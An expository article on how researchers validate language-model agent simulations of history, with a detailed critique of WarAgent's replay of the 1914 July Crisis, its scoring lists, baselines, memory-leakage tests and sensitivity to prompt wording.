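# Checking language-model simulations of history against the historical record

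## How language models are used to simulate history, and what validation means

Researchers simulate history by having a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate language, play the parts of people or states from the past. They describe a situation to the model, let it choose what each party does, and compare the resulting events with the historical record. An LLM that plays a part by choosing actions step by step is called an LLM agent, and the historical record used for comparison is called the ground truth.

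Simulation with LLM agents is a branch of agent-based modelling, in which the overall outcome arises from the interactions of many separate actors. Social scientists have used agent-based models since Thomas Schelling's work on segregation in the early 1970s. Traditionally, the modeller writes each actor's rules by hand, such as a rule to buy grain when its price and the actor's stores both fall below set levels. With LLM agents, the modeller can describe a character in ordinary prose and rely on whatever the model has learned about human behaviour for the rest. A 2023 study that put LLM agents in a virtual world like *The Sims* prompted many more such studies. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. Much of this work concerns social media. Historical projects include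 WarAgent, in which LLM agents play the countries of the world wars, and BattleAgent, which simulates medieval battles.

### The simulation loop

In an invented example, a chronicle records that in the spring of 1412 the town of Brack closed its bridge to grain carts bound for neighbouring Holm, and that eleven days later Holm paid the toll Brack was demanding. A researcher sets up two LLM agents, one for each town council.

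Each agent gets a profile, perhaps a page of text on the town's wealth, allies and aims, and a list of permitted actions: send an envoy, seize a cart, hire soldiers, pay, wait. The list keeps the agent's answers in a form the program can process. It also limits what can happen, since an agent can't appeal to the bishop unless that action is on the list. Simulations of modern crises also use profiles and lists of actions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), each LLM plays a nation and works from a national description, a scenario and a set of actions.

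The simulation then proceeds in rounds, here one per day. On day one the program sends Holm's agent its profile, the list and the news about the bridge, and the agent answers "send an envoy", with a message. Brack's agent receives the message and picks "wait". A fixed rule can then settle the consequences, for example by taking 55 sacks from the 330 in Holm's granary for each day without carts. Alternatively, a second LLM can act as referee, reading both moves and writing down what came of them. Concordia, a software framework for such simulations, includes ready-made referees called "game masters", as *ABSClaw* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. The program adds the result to each agent's memory, a running record that goes into the next day's prompt, and a new round begins. A run is one complete execution, from the closing of the bridge to payment, battle or a preset last day.

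How much the designer leaves to the language model matters a good deal. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI companies, their regulators and their funders. Its LLM agents make only strategic choices, such as how to split a budget, while fixed rules compute scores, market shares and customers' reactions. Each agent can see public information and its own private notes, but never the true values stored in the program. A historical simulation needs the same separation between what the program stores and what each agent sees, or one side will know from the start how long the other intends to hold out.

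Because an LLM's output is partly random, a second run from the same starting point can go differently. One altered phrase in the envoy's message changes the reply, and the difference grows. Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado (2026), in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity*, tried to remove this randomness from a very small historical simulation, in which a young warrior of the first century BC comes to collect a repaired sword from a blacksmith in north-western Iberia. They ran the model on machines they controlled, had it always choose the most probable next word, and reloaded it before every call. Two servers with the same type of graphics processor then produced identical output, but a different type of processor gave slightly different results from the second turn on. When they left the model loaded between calls, repeated runs diverged even on the same hardware.

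They do this because, in their view, a simulation nobody can audit is not scientific evidence, however plausible its story. That seems right, but exact repetition reproduces only one of the many paths the agents might have taken, and the repeated result can still be wrong.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification means checking that the program does what its author intended, and it comes before any comparison of a run with the chronicle. If a bug subtracts the 55 sacks twice a day, Holm gives in too early, and reading about medieval towns won't explain why. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, recall that some findings of older agent-based models turned out to be software errors.

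Calibration means adjusting a simulation's settings until its output fits known data. With 330 sacks of grain and a consumption of 55 a day, Holm runs out and pays on day six. If the researcher lowers consumption to 30, Holm pays on day eleven, as in the chronicle. This is fine as long as nobody then presents day eleven as a success of the simulation. LLM agents have many more such settings, and they are vaguer. For example, adding the word "proud" to Holm's profile may make it resist three days longer. Larooij and Törnberg found that nearly all the studies they examined used an LLM without further training, so calibration meant rewording prompts, generally to make the output look more convincing.

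Validation means checking that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. The standard account, *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2012), calls this operational validity and requires the accuracy to hold across the whole range of conditions in which people intend to use the model. Because validity depends on purpose, a simulation that is good enough to show students how a blockade puts pressure on a town may be useless for estimating how much grain the town had. Sargent also recommends that modellers set the acceptable margin of error before they build the model, or very early on, because a researcher who has already seen that the output is off by two days has an incentive to accept a two-day error.

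Sargent lists the tests that modellers use, which differ greatly in strength. Face validity is the judgement of knowledgeable people that a model or its output looks reasonable, with no measured comparison. Event validity compares the events in the simulation with those in the real system. To check internal validity, modellers repeat the run many times and see how much the results vary. Historical data validation uses part of the record to build the model and the rest, the held-out data, to test it. In predictive validation, modellers make a forecast and later compare it with what happened.

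Simulations of history cover past events, so historians test them by retrodiction, which means simulating an outcome that the builders already know. Held-out data are the natural safeguard against fitting the simulation to that outcome, but they work only if neither the builders nor the language model has seen them.

### What a simulation can match

A run of the bridge quarrel can match the chronicle's final result, that Holm pays. It can match a quantity, such as the eleven days or the sum of money. It can match the sequence of events: an envoy, a refusal, a seized cart and then payment. Or it can match the reasons, so that Holm pays because the granary is empty rather than because its council is afraid.

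The final result is the easiest part of the record to match by chance, because there are often only two or three possible results. A match should therefore be compared with a baseline, a trivial rule whose score shows how much of the agreement needs no simulation. For example, the rule "the blockaded town always pays" gives the correct result for Holm without any agents. Error in quantities can be measured properly, but quantities are also the easiest to tune. The order of events is harder to match by chance, though less hard than it looks, because many orders are impossible. For instance, nobody can refuse an envoy who has not arrived. Reasons are the hardest to check. The record seldom gives them beyond dispute, and an LLM agent's explanation for its move is also generated text, which may have little to do with what produced the move.

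A change to a simulation can make it more accurate on one measure and less accurate on others, so checking only one measure can mislead. *Model Capacity Frontier* (Zhao, Li and Shirado, 2026) simulated about 12,300 people leaving a university ceremony in a stadium and compared the simulation with video on three measures: how many people were in one part of the stadium over time, where they stood within it, and which way they walked. Adding a layer of LLM decisions to a conventional crowd model improved the match on walking direction but worsened it on the other two measures.

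### One event is one data point

Suppose Holm pays in 90 of 100 runs of simulation A and in 50 of 100 runs of simulation B, and the chronicle reports that Holm paid. This favours A by only 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, which is weak evidence. Ten independent quarrels of the same kind, all ending in payment, would favour A by 1.8¹⁰ to 1, or about 357 to 1. But for most events that interest historians, there aren't nine other comparable cases.

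Running A ten thousand times does not help, because it only measures A's behaviour more precisely. Nor does a low score prove that a simulation is bad. If Holm had a one in ten chance of paying and happened to pay, a perfectly accurate simulation would disagree with the chronicle nine times out of ten. The variation between runs may also be misleading. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) repeats a frequent complaint that LLM agents lack the diversity of human behaviour. If they do, a result of 90 runs in 100 may partly reflect how alike the agents are.

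Researchers can get more evidence from one event by comparing many of its details, such as dates, messages and losses, but these details depend on one another. Once Brack has refused the envoy, the seized cart becomes likely, so five matching steps provide less evidence than five independent observations. Sargent warns that a statistical test becomes "meaningless" when there are too few data from the real system, because the margin of uncertainty is too wide to be useful. The stadium study partly addressed this problem. Its cameras recorded the same ceremony in 2025 and 2026, and the researchers gave each version of the simulation the worse of its two yearly scores, so that none could do well by copying the accidents of a single afternoon.

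### The right outcome from the wrong process

A simulation can match the historical record in detail through a process unrelated to what happened in the past. This is an example of equifinality, in which different mechanisms produce the same observed outcome. Holm might pay on day eleven because its granary is emptying, because its profile describes the council as timid, or, if the quarrel were real and famous, because the model had read how it ended.

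Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that the central weakness of current work is that a simulation that reproduces an outcome shows only one way it could arise. The simulated mechanism is sufficient to produce the outcome, but it hasn't been shown to be necessary. They use an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that a slide rule multiplies numbers correctly with logarithmic scales, although most people don't multiply that way.

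They propose a scale that grades simulations by how much of the claim could turn out to be false. At Level 0 the simulation runs, but no one has defined the outcome it should produce. At Level 1 the researchers have defined what counts as reproducing the outcome, and the only claim that can be false is that the simulation reproduces it. Level 2 adds a hypothesis about the cause and specifies which part of the program represents which part of the world. Level 3 adds evidence for those links. A simulated Holm that pays on day eleven is at Level 1. It reaches Level 2 once the researcher claims that hunger forced the payment and that the sack rule represents hunger, and Level 3 when, for example, granary accounts support the figure of 30 sacks a day.

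The difference matters most for a counterfactual run, in which a researcher changes a historical condition. If the researcher doubles the granary, a Holm driven by hunger should hold out longer, while a Holm that pays because its profile calls it timid may pay on the same day as before. The two versions are indistinguishable until a condition changes, and the record does not show what would have happened then. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Level 1 simulations cannot support such counterfactual questions. They accept that a model with no plausible mechanism can still be used for prediction, to the extent that its users can check the predictions against what happens, much as a barometer helps to forecast weather that it does not cause. Researchers still disagree about how far simulations of history may go beyond reproducing the record.

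### How researchers validate in practice

The best evidence on what the field does is a review by Larooij and Törnberg, which appeared in April 2025 as a preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, and that November in the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review*. They searched Scopus on 27 March 2025, found 209 papers, followed up reference lists, and kept 35 studies that aim to reproduce human social behaviour with several interacting LLM agents. Of these, 15 relied on subjective judgement alone, and in 22 it was what the preprint calls the only primary technique. Subjective judgement here includes assessment by experts (often the studies' own authors) or paid online workers, loose comparison with familiar social patterns, and, in some studies, another LLM's ratings of how believable the output was. Twelve studies used data from real people as a main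 test.

Larooij and Törnberg's sample includes WarAgent, which was better validated than many. WarAgent used expert judgments of whether the countries' actions suited their profiles, compared alliances and declarations of war with the historical record, and tried out altered conditions. Larooij and Törnberg object that in much of the rest of the sample, even the measured comparisons often test the wrong thing. A study of how a platform's algorithm affects its users, for example, may test whether the simulated posts read like real ones. The same mistake in a historical simulation would be to judge the style of a diplomatic telegram when the question is whether the alliance held.

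Only one person classified the 35 papers. Few of the papers deal with the past, so the counts reflect the habits of a young field more than the quality of historical simulations. Those habits seem to have lasted. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026), published a year later, still criticizes the use of a few selected transcripts as proof of realism, with little measurement of how runs vary and few baselines.

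Most of the reviewed studies also rest on one run, which Larooij and Törnberg attribute partly to cost. At June 2025 prices, a simulation with 100 agents, each having ten interactions in each of 100 steps, cost about $5 a run on OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 on the larger GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives $500,000 for the larger model, which is inconsistent with its own prices.) Cost is a reasonable justification for not exploring every setting, but not for failing to repeat the main run ten times, especially in a simulation with only a handful of countries.

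Larooij and Törnberg think simulations are harder to validate when they use LLMs instead of hand-written rules. A reader can inspect a rule about sacks of grain, but nobody can trace why billions of parameters led an agent to choose "pay", and the same prompt may give "wait" next time. The models also misrepresent people, tending towards stereotypes and exaggerated politeness, which is a problem when simulating a war council. They also can't check internally whether their output is true, and this problem grows when the situation is unlike anything in their training text.

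Simulating history poses a further difficulty because a model's training text includes history books. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model may reproduce past events from that text instead of generating behaviour afresh, so an apparently emergent result may be a finding that was already in the text. Simulating an obscure quarrel like that of Brack and Holm would reduce this risk, but the model would have less relevant training text to draw on, and the researcher would have fewer records to check the simulation against.

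## The outbreak of the First World War

WarAgent is an early and much-cited attempt to replay the start of a real war with LLM agents. Wenyue Hua and colleagues presented it in *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) and revised the paper in January 2024. They simulated the outbreak of both world wars and the Warring States period of ancient China, but mostly analyzed 1914. Among later papers, *Retrieval-Augmented Simulacra* (2025) credits WarAgent with showing that LLMs with suitable background information can build diplomatic relations "close to historical facts", and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists it among its predecessors. Hua and colleagues also printed their scoring lists, some of their prompts and the log of one run, so anyone can recompute parts of the result.

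The real crisis lasted just over five weeks. The historian Annika Mombauer describes it in *July Crisis 1914*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. A Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support in early July, the two governments planned in secret, and on 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum designed to be unacceptable. Serbia agreed to almost all of it, but Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. Germany and Russia were at war by 1 August, and Britain entered on 4 August, after German troops had invaded Belgium.

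### How WarAgent replays the crisis

Eight agents play Britain, France, the German Empire, Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. Each has a profile with six headings: leadership, military capability, resources, historical background, key policy and public morale. Britain's profile lists 46 million people, 530,000 soldiers and a navy larger than the next two combined. France's includes its loss of Alsace-Lorraine to Germany, and the United States has the policy "Keep safe and keep rich".

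A run begins with a trigger, a short statement of what has just happened. The program then asks each agent to identify possible allies and then possible enemies, recommend actions, and draw a conclusion. An agent can wait, mobilise its army, declare war, send a message, or propose an alliance, a non-intervention treaty or a peace agreement. A second LLM, which Hua and colleagues call the secretary, checks each move for correct form and basic logic. For instance, a country can't accept an alliance that nobody has offered. After four failed exchanges, the secretary rewrites the move itself. For each agent, the program keeps a table of the wars, alliances and treaties that agent could know about, and puts a summary of it into the next prompt.

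In the printed run, Austria-Hungary's agent declares war on Serbia in round 1. In round 2, Germany's agent declares war on Serbia, Russia's declares war on Austria-Hungary, and Britain and France become allies. France and Russia are at war with Germany in round 3, and Britain joins them in round 4. Some messages are strange. Russia, then an autocracy, writes to the United States that it values "democracy and self-determination", and Germany asks Britain for an alliance in the same round that Britain declares war on it.

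Most of what historians study in the July Crisis is missing from this run. Nobody issues an ultimatum, and Austria-Hungary goes to war without first securing Germany's support. Belgium has no agent, although Mombauer argues that the British cabinet could not decide to support France until Germany violated Belgian neutrality. The simulated Austria-Hungary also has a much better reason for war than the real one had. In the simulation's trigger event, Serbia sent assassins who killed the king of Country A (Austria-Hungary). In 1914 the victim was the heir, the Serbian government had not approved the plot, and evidence of Serbian involvement was hard to come by.

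### What the scores measure

Hua and colleagues ran each model seven times and compared the situation at round 6 with lists drawn from Wikipedia summaries. They scored wars and mobilisation with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Both omissions and false additions lower it. For example, Hua and colleagues quote a GPT-3.5 run that produced eight wars, including Britain against France and Serbia against the United States. Two of the eight are on their list of five true wars. Together the two sets contain eleven different wars, so this run scores 2/11, or 0.18.

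For alliances, they measured how similar two groupings are, counting the allies of an ally as allies. Under that rule, their list divides the eight countries into Britain, France, Russia and Serbia on one side, Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire on the other, and the United States alone. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Model | Scenario | Alliances | War declarations | Mobilisation |
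|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | First World War | 77.78 | 54.60 | 92.09 |
| GPT-4 | Second World War | 73.69 | 45.89 | 75.48 |
| GPT-4 | Warring States | 78.32 | not scored | 100.00 |
| Claude-2 | First World War | 60.69 | 16.76 | 97.96 |
| Claude-2 | Second World War | 42.86 | 42.06 | 75.25 |
| Claude-2 | Warring States | 51.09 | not scored | 67.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | First World War | 43.28 | 7.83 | 78.06 |
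| GPT-3.5 | Second World War | 12.18 | 0.00 | 65.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | Warring States | 18.44 | not scored | 78.34 |

Hua and colleagues report that a world war broke out in every one of these simulations. GPT-3.5 always produced a world war but scored only 7.83 on who was at war with whom. In the run quoted above, Austria-Hungary and Serbia are not at war with each other, though the assassination directly involved those two countries. Checking only whether a general war broke out would give GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same perfect score.

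### What trivial rules would score

The simplest baseline for mobilisation is to predict that every country mobilises. On the 1914 list, seven of the eight countries mobilised, all but the United States, so this rule scores 87.5. GPT-4 scores 92.09, less than five points better, and GPT-3.5 scores worse than the rule. For the Warring States, the list contains all seven states, so the rule scores 100, the same as GPT-4. For the Second World War, the printed log has nine countries and the list has six mobilised ones, so the rule scores 66.7, against 75.48 for GPT-4.

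Claude-2 scored well above the rule on mobilisation in 1914, with 97.96, which is what six perfect runs and one with a single country missing would average. It scored only 16.76 on war declarations, so it was much better at predicting which countries would mobilise than whom they would fight.

The alliance score needs a baseline too. In its usual normalised form, the measure is

2 × I / (H₁ + H₂)

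where H₁ and H₂ measure, in bits, how finely each grouping divides the countries, and I is the information the two groupings share. The true blocs of four, three and one have H = 1.41 bits. Eight countries with no alliances at all have H = 3 bits, and since I is then also 1.41, they score 2 × 1.41 / (1.41 + 3), or 0.64. On this version a world without alliances would beat both Claude-2 and GPT-3.5. Other versions correct for chance and would give it zero. Hua and colleagues cite work on this correction but don't specify which version they used, so the reader can't tell how good a score of 60 is.

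War declarations are the best test of the three because trivial rules do badly on them. Predicting only that Austria-Hungary goes to war with Serbia scores 1/5, or 20. Predicting war between all 28 possible pairs, which include the five true wars, scores 5/28, or 17.9. Picking five pairs at random scores about 11 on average. Claude-2 and GPT-3.5 score below the first two rules, and GPT-3.5 also scores below random choice. GPT-4 scores 54.60, far above all of these.

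In all seven runs, GPT-4's agents put Austria-Hungary at war with Serbia and Russia, and Germany at war with Russia. France and Germany fought in five of the seven runs. In every run, Britain allied with France, Germany with Austria-Hungary, and Serbia with Russia. In one run, however, Britain and France joined Germany and Austria-Hungary against Russia and Serbia. The profiles supply many of the motives, such as France's grievance against Germany, but GPT-4 had to infer the alliances from them, which the other two models mostly could not do. Hua and colleagues note that those models failed to apply the principle that the enemy of an enemy is an ally.

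### Which wars count as true

The score for wars also depends on the list of true wars, which is wrong however its period is read. Hua and colleagues set the period as 28 June to 4 August 1914, but describe the list as covering declarations before the Battle of Liège, which they date to 6 August. The list contains five pairs of countries: Austria-Hungary and Serbia, Russia and Austria-Hungary, Germany and Serbia, Russia and Germany, and France and Germany.

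Two of these wars began on 6 August, according to the National Army Museum's pages *Austria-Hungary declares war on Russia* and *Serbia declares war on Germany*. Yet the list omits Britain's war with Germany, which began on 4 August. No cut-off date can explain this, because any date late enough to include the wars of 6 August also includes Britain's. Because of the omission, a run scores lower if its simulated Britain goes to war with Germany, as the real one did. Britain did so in only one of GPT-4's seven runs, so the score doesn't reflect the most important thing GPT-4 usually got wrong.

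Hua and colleagues report that the run with the most war declarations had six pairs at war, the five on their list plus Britain and Germany. The table shows how the run's score changes with the record. It also includes the printed log, in which Austria-Hungary is also at war with France and Britain, making eight pairs by round 5. The first six appear in the same order in both accounts, so the log is probably from the same run and includes two wars that the summary left out.

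| Record | Pairs at war | Score of the six pairs | Score of the eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues' list | 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Declarations by 4 August 1914 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Declarations by 6 August | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Declarations by 12 August | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

By 4 August the pairs actually at war were Austria-Hungary and Serbia, Germany and Russia, Germany and France, and Germany and Britain. The six simulated pairs include these four and two others, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. By 6 August all six pairs were at war, so the score is 1.00. By 12 August Britain and France were also at war with Austria-Hungary, and the log matches the record exactly.

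Even the dates vary between sources. Oxford German Network's *History 1914* dates Britain's declaration of war to 5 August, while Century Ireland, a history site hosted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, carries the announcement that a state of war existed from 11 pm on 4 August. That was midnight in Berlin, which may explain the difference. With the Oxford date and a cut-off of 4 August, the six-pair run would score 0.50. Nothing in the simulation ties a round to a date, so a researcher who had seen the results could choose almost any score between 0.50 and 1.00 by moving the cut-off by up to eight days. Hua and colleagues don't seem to have done this, as their own list gives the run less than the best available score. The example shows why researchers need to fix the list and the cut-off before they see the results.

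The perfect match for 12 August is also less impressive than it looks, because the eight wars are every possible war between Britain, France, Russia and Serbia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Once the agents have formed these two camps, assuming that every country fights everyone in the other camp gives the right list, so the simulation's real success is in sorting the six countries into camps.

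The score ignores who declared war on whom, which also matters if the question is how the war began. In the six-pair run, Russia declares war on Austria-Hungary and Germany, France on Germany, and Germany on Serbia. In 1914 all four of these declarations came from the other side. The simulation gets the direction right only for Austria-Hungary's declaration on Serbia and Britain's on Germany. If direction counts, the six simulated and six real declarations have two in common out of ten distinct ones, and the score falls from 1.00 to 0.20. This is a serious error for a model of 1914, since Mombauer places the decision to provoke a war in Vienna and Berlin.

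The alliance list has a similar weakness. It counts Britain and France as allies, and they form an alliance in all seven GPT-4 runs. But the British government refused to commit itself until the very end of July, and Mombauer reports that Berlin acted on the mistaken assumption that Britain might stay neutral. In the printed run, Britain and France publish their alliance in round 3, before Britain enters the war. A run that matches the list on this point therefore leaves out one of the uncertainties that shaped the real crisis.

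### Did the models remember 1914?

The training data of all three models surely included many accounts of the First World War, so outcome leakage is the obvious worry. Hua and colleagues tried to prevent it by anonymisation. They replaced Britain with "Country B", France with "Country F" and so on, turned Alsace-Lorraine into "two iron mines" and the Dardanelles into the "Allison Strait", and made the archduke a king. They did not change the name of the United States or the facts in the profiles. Country B is still an island to the west of F, G, A and R, with a large colonial empire and the strongest navy in the world. A reader with some knowledge of European history would probably recognise it, and the initial letters make that easier.

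Hua and colleagues did not ask the models whether they recognised the event, but later studies have run similar tests. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in LLMs, had the model GLM-4.7 guess which two countries a masked text was about. With only the country names replaced, it identified both in 45% of pairs in active conflict and 43% of pairs in a state of tension. With capitals, leaders, nationalities and characteristic places masked as well, the figures fell to 10% and 9%. *SocietyBench* (2026), which tests forecasts of events such as a tariff dispute, has three LLMs try to recover the original event and period from the masked text. These results do not show how often GPT-4 would have recognised July 1914, but WarAgent's masking is closer to replacing only the country names.

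The printed first round of the Second World War simulation shows a sign that knowledge of later events leaked into it. The scenario starts with the German invasion of Poland in 1939, yet Britain's agent acknowledges the struggle of the "Free French Forces", which formed only after France's defeat in June 1940. The phrase may have come from a profile or from the model's training.

Hua and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether their simulation relied on the model's memory of the war. In the first, they trained GPT-3.5 further on 108 examples of a false history in which Austria-Hungary never declared war and the First World War never happened. They reasoned that a model relying on memory should then produce peace at least sometimes. None of the seven runs produced peace, so they concluded that the simulation may not rely on what the model had learned about the war.

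The experiment can't support much of that. It used GPT-3.5, whose simulations were mostly nonsense, while the question was whether GPT-4's better results came from memory. A model that starts a world war whatever the circumstances will still do so after training on text that says there was no war. The training examples also used real names, with questions about Archduke Ferdinand and the Serbian reply, while the simulation used masked ones, so GPT-3.5 may not have connected the two. Training on 108 examples also doesn't erase everything a model has learned about 1914. The score for war declarations rose from 7.83 to 15.18 after the model was trained on examples saying there were no declarations, which suggests that scores this low are noisy.

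The second experiment restored the real names and told the agents to replicate the historical record. All three models scored 97.43 on alliances and 100 on mobilisation. They settled into the historical pattern within about two rounds, behaved similarly from run to run, and never signed a non-intervention treaty. The masked simulations varied across models and runs and contained many such treaties. Hua and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the masked agents were not working from memory.

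The gap between the masked and unmasked scores is good evidence that the masked agents were not simply reciting history. GPT-3.5's alliance score rose from 43.28 masked to 97.43 unmasked, so it knew the alliances but did not use that knowledge in the masked runs. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4, whose gap is smaller because it started from 77.78. It may have reasoned well from the profiles, or it may have partly recognised the situation and favoured the alliances it knew. Better models improve at both, so GPT-4's lead over the other two models doesn't show which explanation is right.

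The design also changed the names and the instruction at the same time. Separating their effects requires all four combinations, and the most useful one, real names with no instruction to follow history, is missing. If scores had barely changed in that condition, recognition of the names would matter little. *SocietyBench* made this comparison and found that restoring real names and dates improved the accuracy of its forecasts by only 1.0 point on average.

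The drop in GPT-4's war score in the second experiment is not evidence against recall, though it may look like it. With real names, the score fell from 54.60 to 14.17, while the low scores of the other two models rose by a few points, to 18.72 for Claude-2 and 13.19 for GPT-3.5. Hua and colleagues explain that the agents declared almost every war of 1914–1918 at once. This can't be the whole explanation. The eight countries fought 14 wars among themselves by 1918, and declaring all 14 would score 5/14, or about 36. Even a set of every possible pair would score 17.9, because it would contain all five wars on the list, so some of the five must have been missing. This is likely because Hua and colleagues scored these runs at round 2 and the masked ones at round 6.

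A model that recognises a scenario may also change its behaviour to fit what the scenario seems to call for. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, audited 576 social simulations with LLM agents. Six recent models identified what a study was investigating from the instructions alone in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers. If this trend holds, masking will have to become more thorough as models improve.

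### Changing the trigger

After scoring the replay, Hua and colleagues gave GPT-4 three other triggers and ran each three times. The first reads "Today is sunny, and nothing special happened". In the second, Germany sinks a British ship, killing ten people, and the two governments dispute whether the ship was civilian. In the third, Russian troops kill hundreds of Austro-Hungarian soldiers in a fight over the Dardanelles.

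The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated by the exact binomial method. Each interval is the range of underlying probabilities of war that are reasonably compatible with the count.

| Trigger | Runs with war | 95% interval for the chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| Anglo-German naval incident | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Austro-Russian clash | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
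| Assassination (the main simulation) | 7 of 7 | 59% to 100% |

The rise from 0 to 1 to 2 wars is almost no evidence that the trigger mattered. If the trigger made no difference between the first and third cases, and two of their six runs ended in war, both would be Dardanelles runs one time in five. Even a result of three wars against none would occur by chance one time in 20. Three runs per condition are too few for comparisons of this kind.

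The comparison with the main simulation gives stronger evidence. Of the ten runs with either the assassination or no event, only the three with no event were peaceful. Chance alone would produce this arrangement once in 120 times. GPT-4's agents do respond to the assassination, which counts in the simulation's favour.

The peaceful runs also cast doubt on the scores. In all three, where sunny weather was the only event, the agents formed one bloc of France, Britain, Russia and Serbia and another of Germany and Austria-Hungary. By round 5 all eight countries had mobilised, including the United States. This scores 87.5 on the 1914 mobilisation list. The two blocs reach about 0.89 on the normalised alliance score, better than GPT-4's average in the main simulation. A simulation without an assassination or a war would therefore do well on two of the three measures. Those two measures mostly test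 what the profiles contain, and only the war score tests the outbreak.

It's also odd that eight countries mobilise without provocation, since the real powers did not keep their armies mobilised through the quiet months before Sarajevo. One reason may be that the default instruction tells each agent it is "playing a virtual war game" and should maximise its country's chances of winning and survival.

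### Armies, resources and wording

Next, Hua and colleagues cut Germany's army from 0.89 to 0.3 million men and its navy from 1.3 to 0.4 million tons, and tripled France's. In one version they changed only the figures, and in the other they also described how the forces ranked in the world. Neither change made Germany enter the war later or France more willing to declare it. Germany went to war in rounds 2, 3 and 7 in the first version and in round 4 both times in the second. The average is round 4, which they describe as similar to the default. Five runs with entries spread from round 2 to round 7 could not reveal a delay of a round or so, but Germany might be expected to delay longer than that with a third of its army. Cutting Germany's population and economy to a third, and tripling France's, had no obvious effect either.

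Changing the motives described in the profiles had large effects. When Hua and colleagues deleted the history of conflict between France and Germany, the two countries no longer went to war with each other. When they changed American public opinion from isolationist to patriotic and confident, the United States sought alliances with Britain and France in the first round in all three runs. Giving it a more ambitious foreign policy had the same effect.

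They conclude that historical background, policy and public morale matter more for war than military strength. A simpler explanation is that the agents respond to a sentence that suggests what to do and largely ignore a number that doesn't. The historical evidence favours this explanation. Mombauer reports that Germany's leaders thought they could still win a war in 1914 but would soon be unable to, because Russia was enlarging its army and improving its railways. Relative strength was central to their reasoning. If tripling or cutting an army makes no visible difference in a simulation, the simulation can't be reproducing that reasoning, even where it reproduces the war.

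The wording of the general instructions had the largest effect. Hua and colleagues wrote an "aggressive" version that told agents to carry out actions such as declarations of war promptly where necessary, and a "conservative" version that told them to be cautious about such decisions. They ran each version three times for ten rounds. With the aggressive wording, agents declared war in round 1. With the conservative wording, they formed alliances and signed non-intervention treaties and peace agreements but never declared war. The difference between the aggressive and default wording is less clear than Hua and colleagues suggest. They report that wars usually take several rounds to begin under the default wording, but Austria-Hungary declares war in round 1 of the default run they print.

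A researcher could make WarAgent's simulated war start early, late or never by choosing between a few phrases in the prompt, and the historical record gives no way to decide which phrase describes the governments of 1914. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats instructions of this sort as a general flaw in the field, and found that 50.6% of the prompts it examined imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. The WarAgent researchers made the problem visible by openly varying the wording as an experiment.

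### Was the war bound to come?

When Hua and colleagues changed the triggers in their simulation, the agents mobilised and formed hostile blocs even when there was no trigger. They argue that small incidents will always happen sooner or later, so a war on the scale of the First World War was "bound to occur eventually". Elsewhere they ask readers to treat simulation results as suggestions, not definitive conclusions, but they do not qualify their claim about 1914 in this way.

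The runs don't support the claim that the war was inevitable. War did not break out in any run without a trigger, or in two of the three runs with the naval incident. These results would imply inevitability only if crises kept coming, each had the same independent chance of causing a war, and nothing was learned or changed in between. Under those assumptions, if each crisis had a one-in-three chance of causing a war, the chance of at least one war over five crises would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. But with only three runs, the chance per crisis could be anywhere between 1% and 91%, which puts the chance over five crises anywhere from 4% to near certainty. The same argument would also make any war with a non-zero chance inevitable in the long run, whatever the simulation shows.

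The assumption that crises are alike is also historically doubtful. Mombauer points out that the great powers had settled several earlier crises through conferences and mediation, which she calls crucial background to 1914. She also notes that the governments believed a major war was inevitable, and that this fatalism influenced their decisions. An LLM trained on what those statesmen and their historians wrote may well have absorbed some of that belief. Historians still disagree about the origins of the war, but Mombauer judges that a European war was not inevitable even after the assassination. She argues that the crisis escalated because some leaders, above all in Vienna and Berlin, were willing to risk war. The conservative runs, in which cautious agents faced the same profiles and never declared war, are easier to reconcile with her explanation than with the view that war was inevitable.

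## Economic history and the problem of recall

WarAgent's memory tests could not settle whether GPT-4 had inferred the alliances of 1914 or recalled them, partly because there was only one outbreak to test. Economic history offers more test cases because governments and stock exchanges have published thousands of dated figures. Researchers can ask a model for hundreds of past outcomes and check each one. As a result, most of the measured evidence on outcome leakage (knowledge of the real result reaching a simulation or forecast) comes from economists, who call it lookahead bias.

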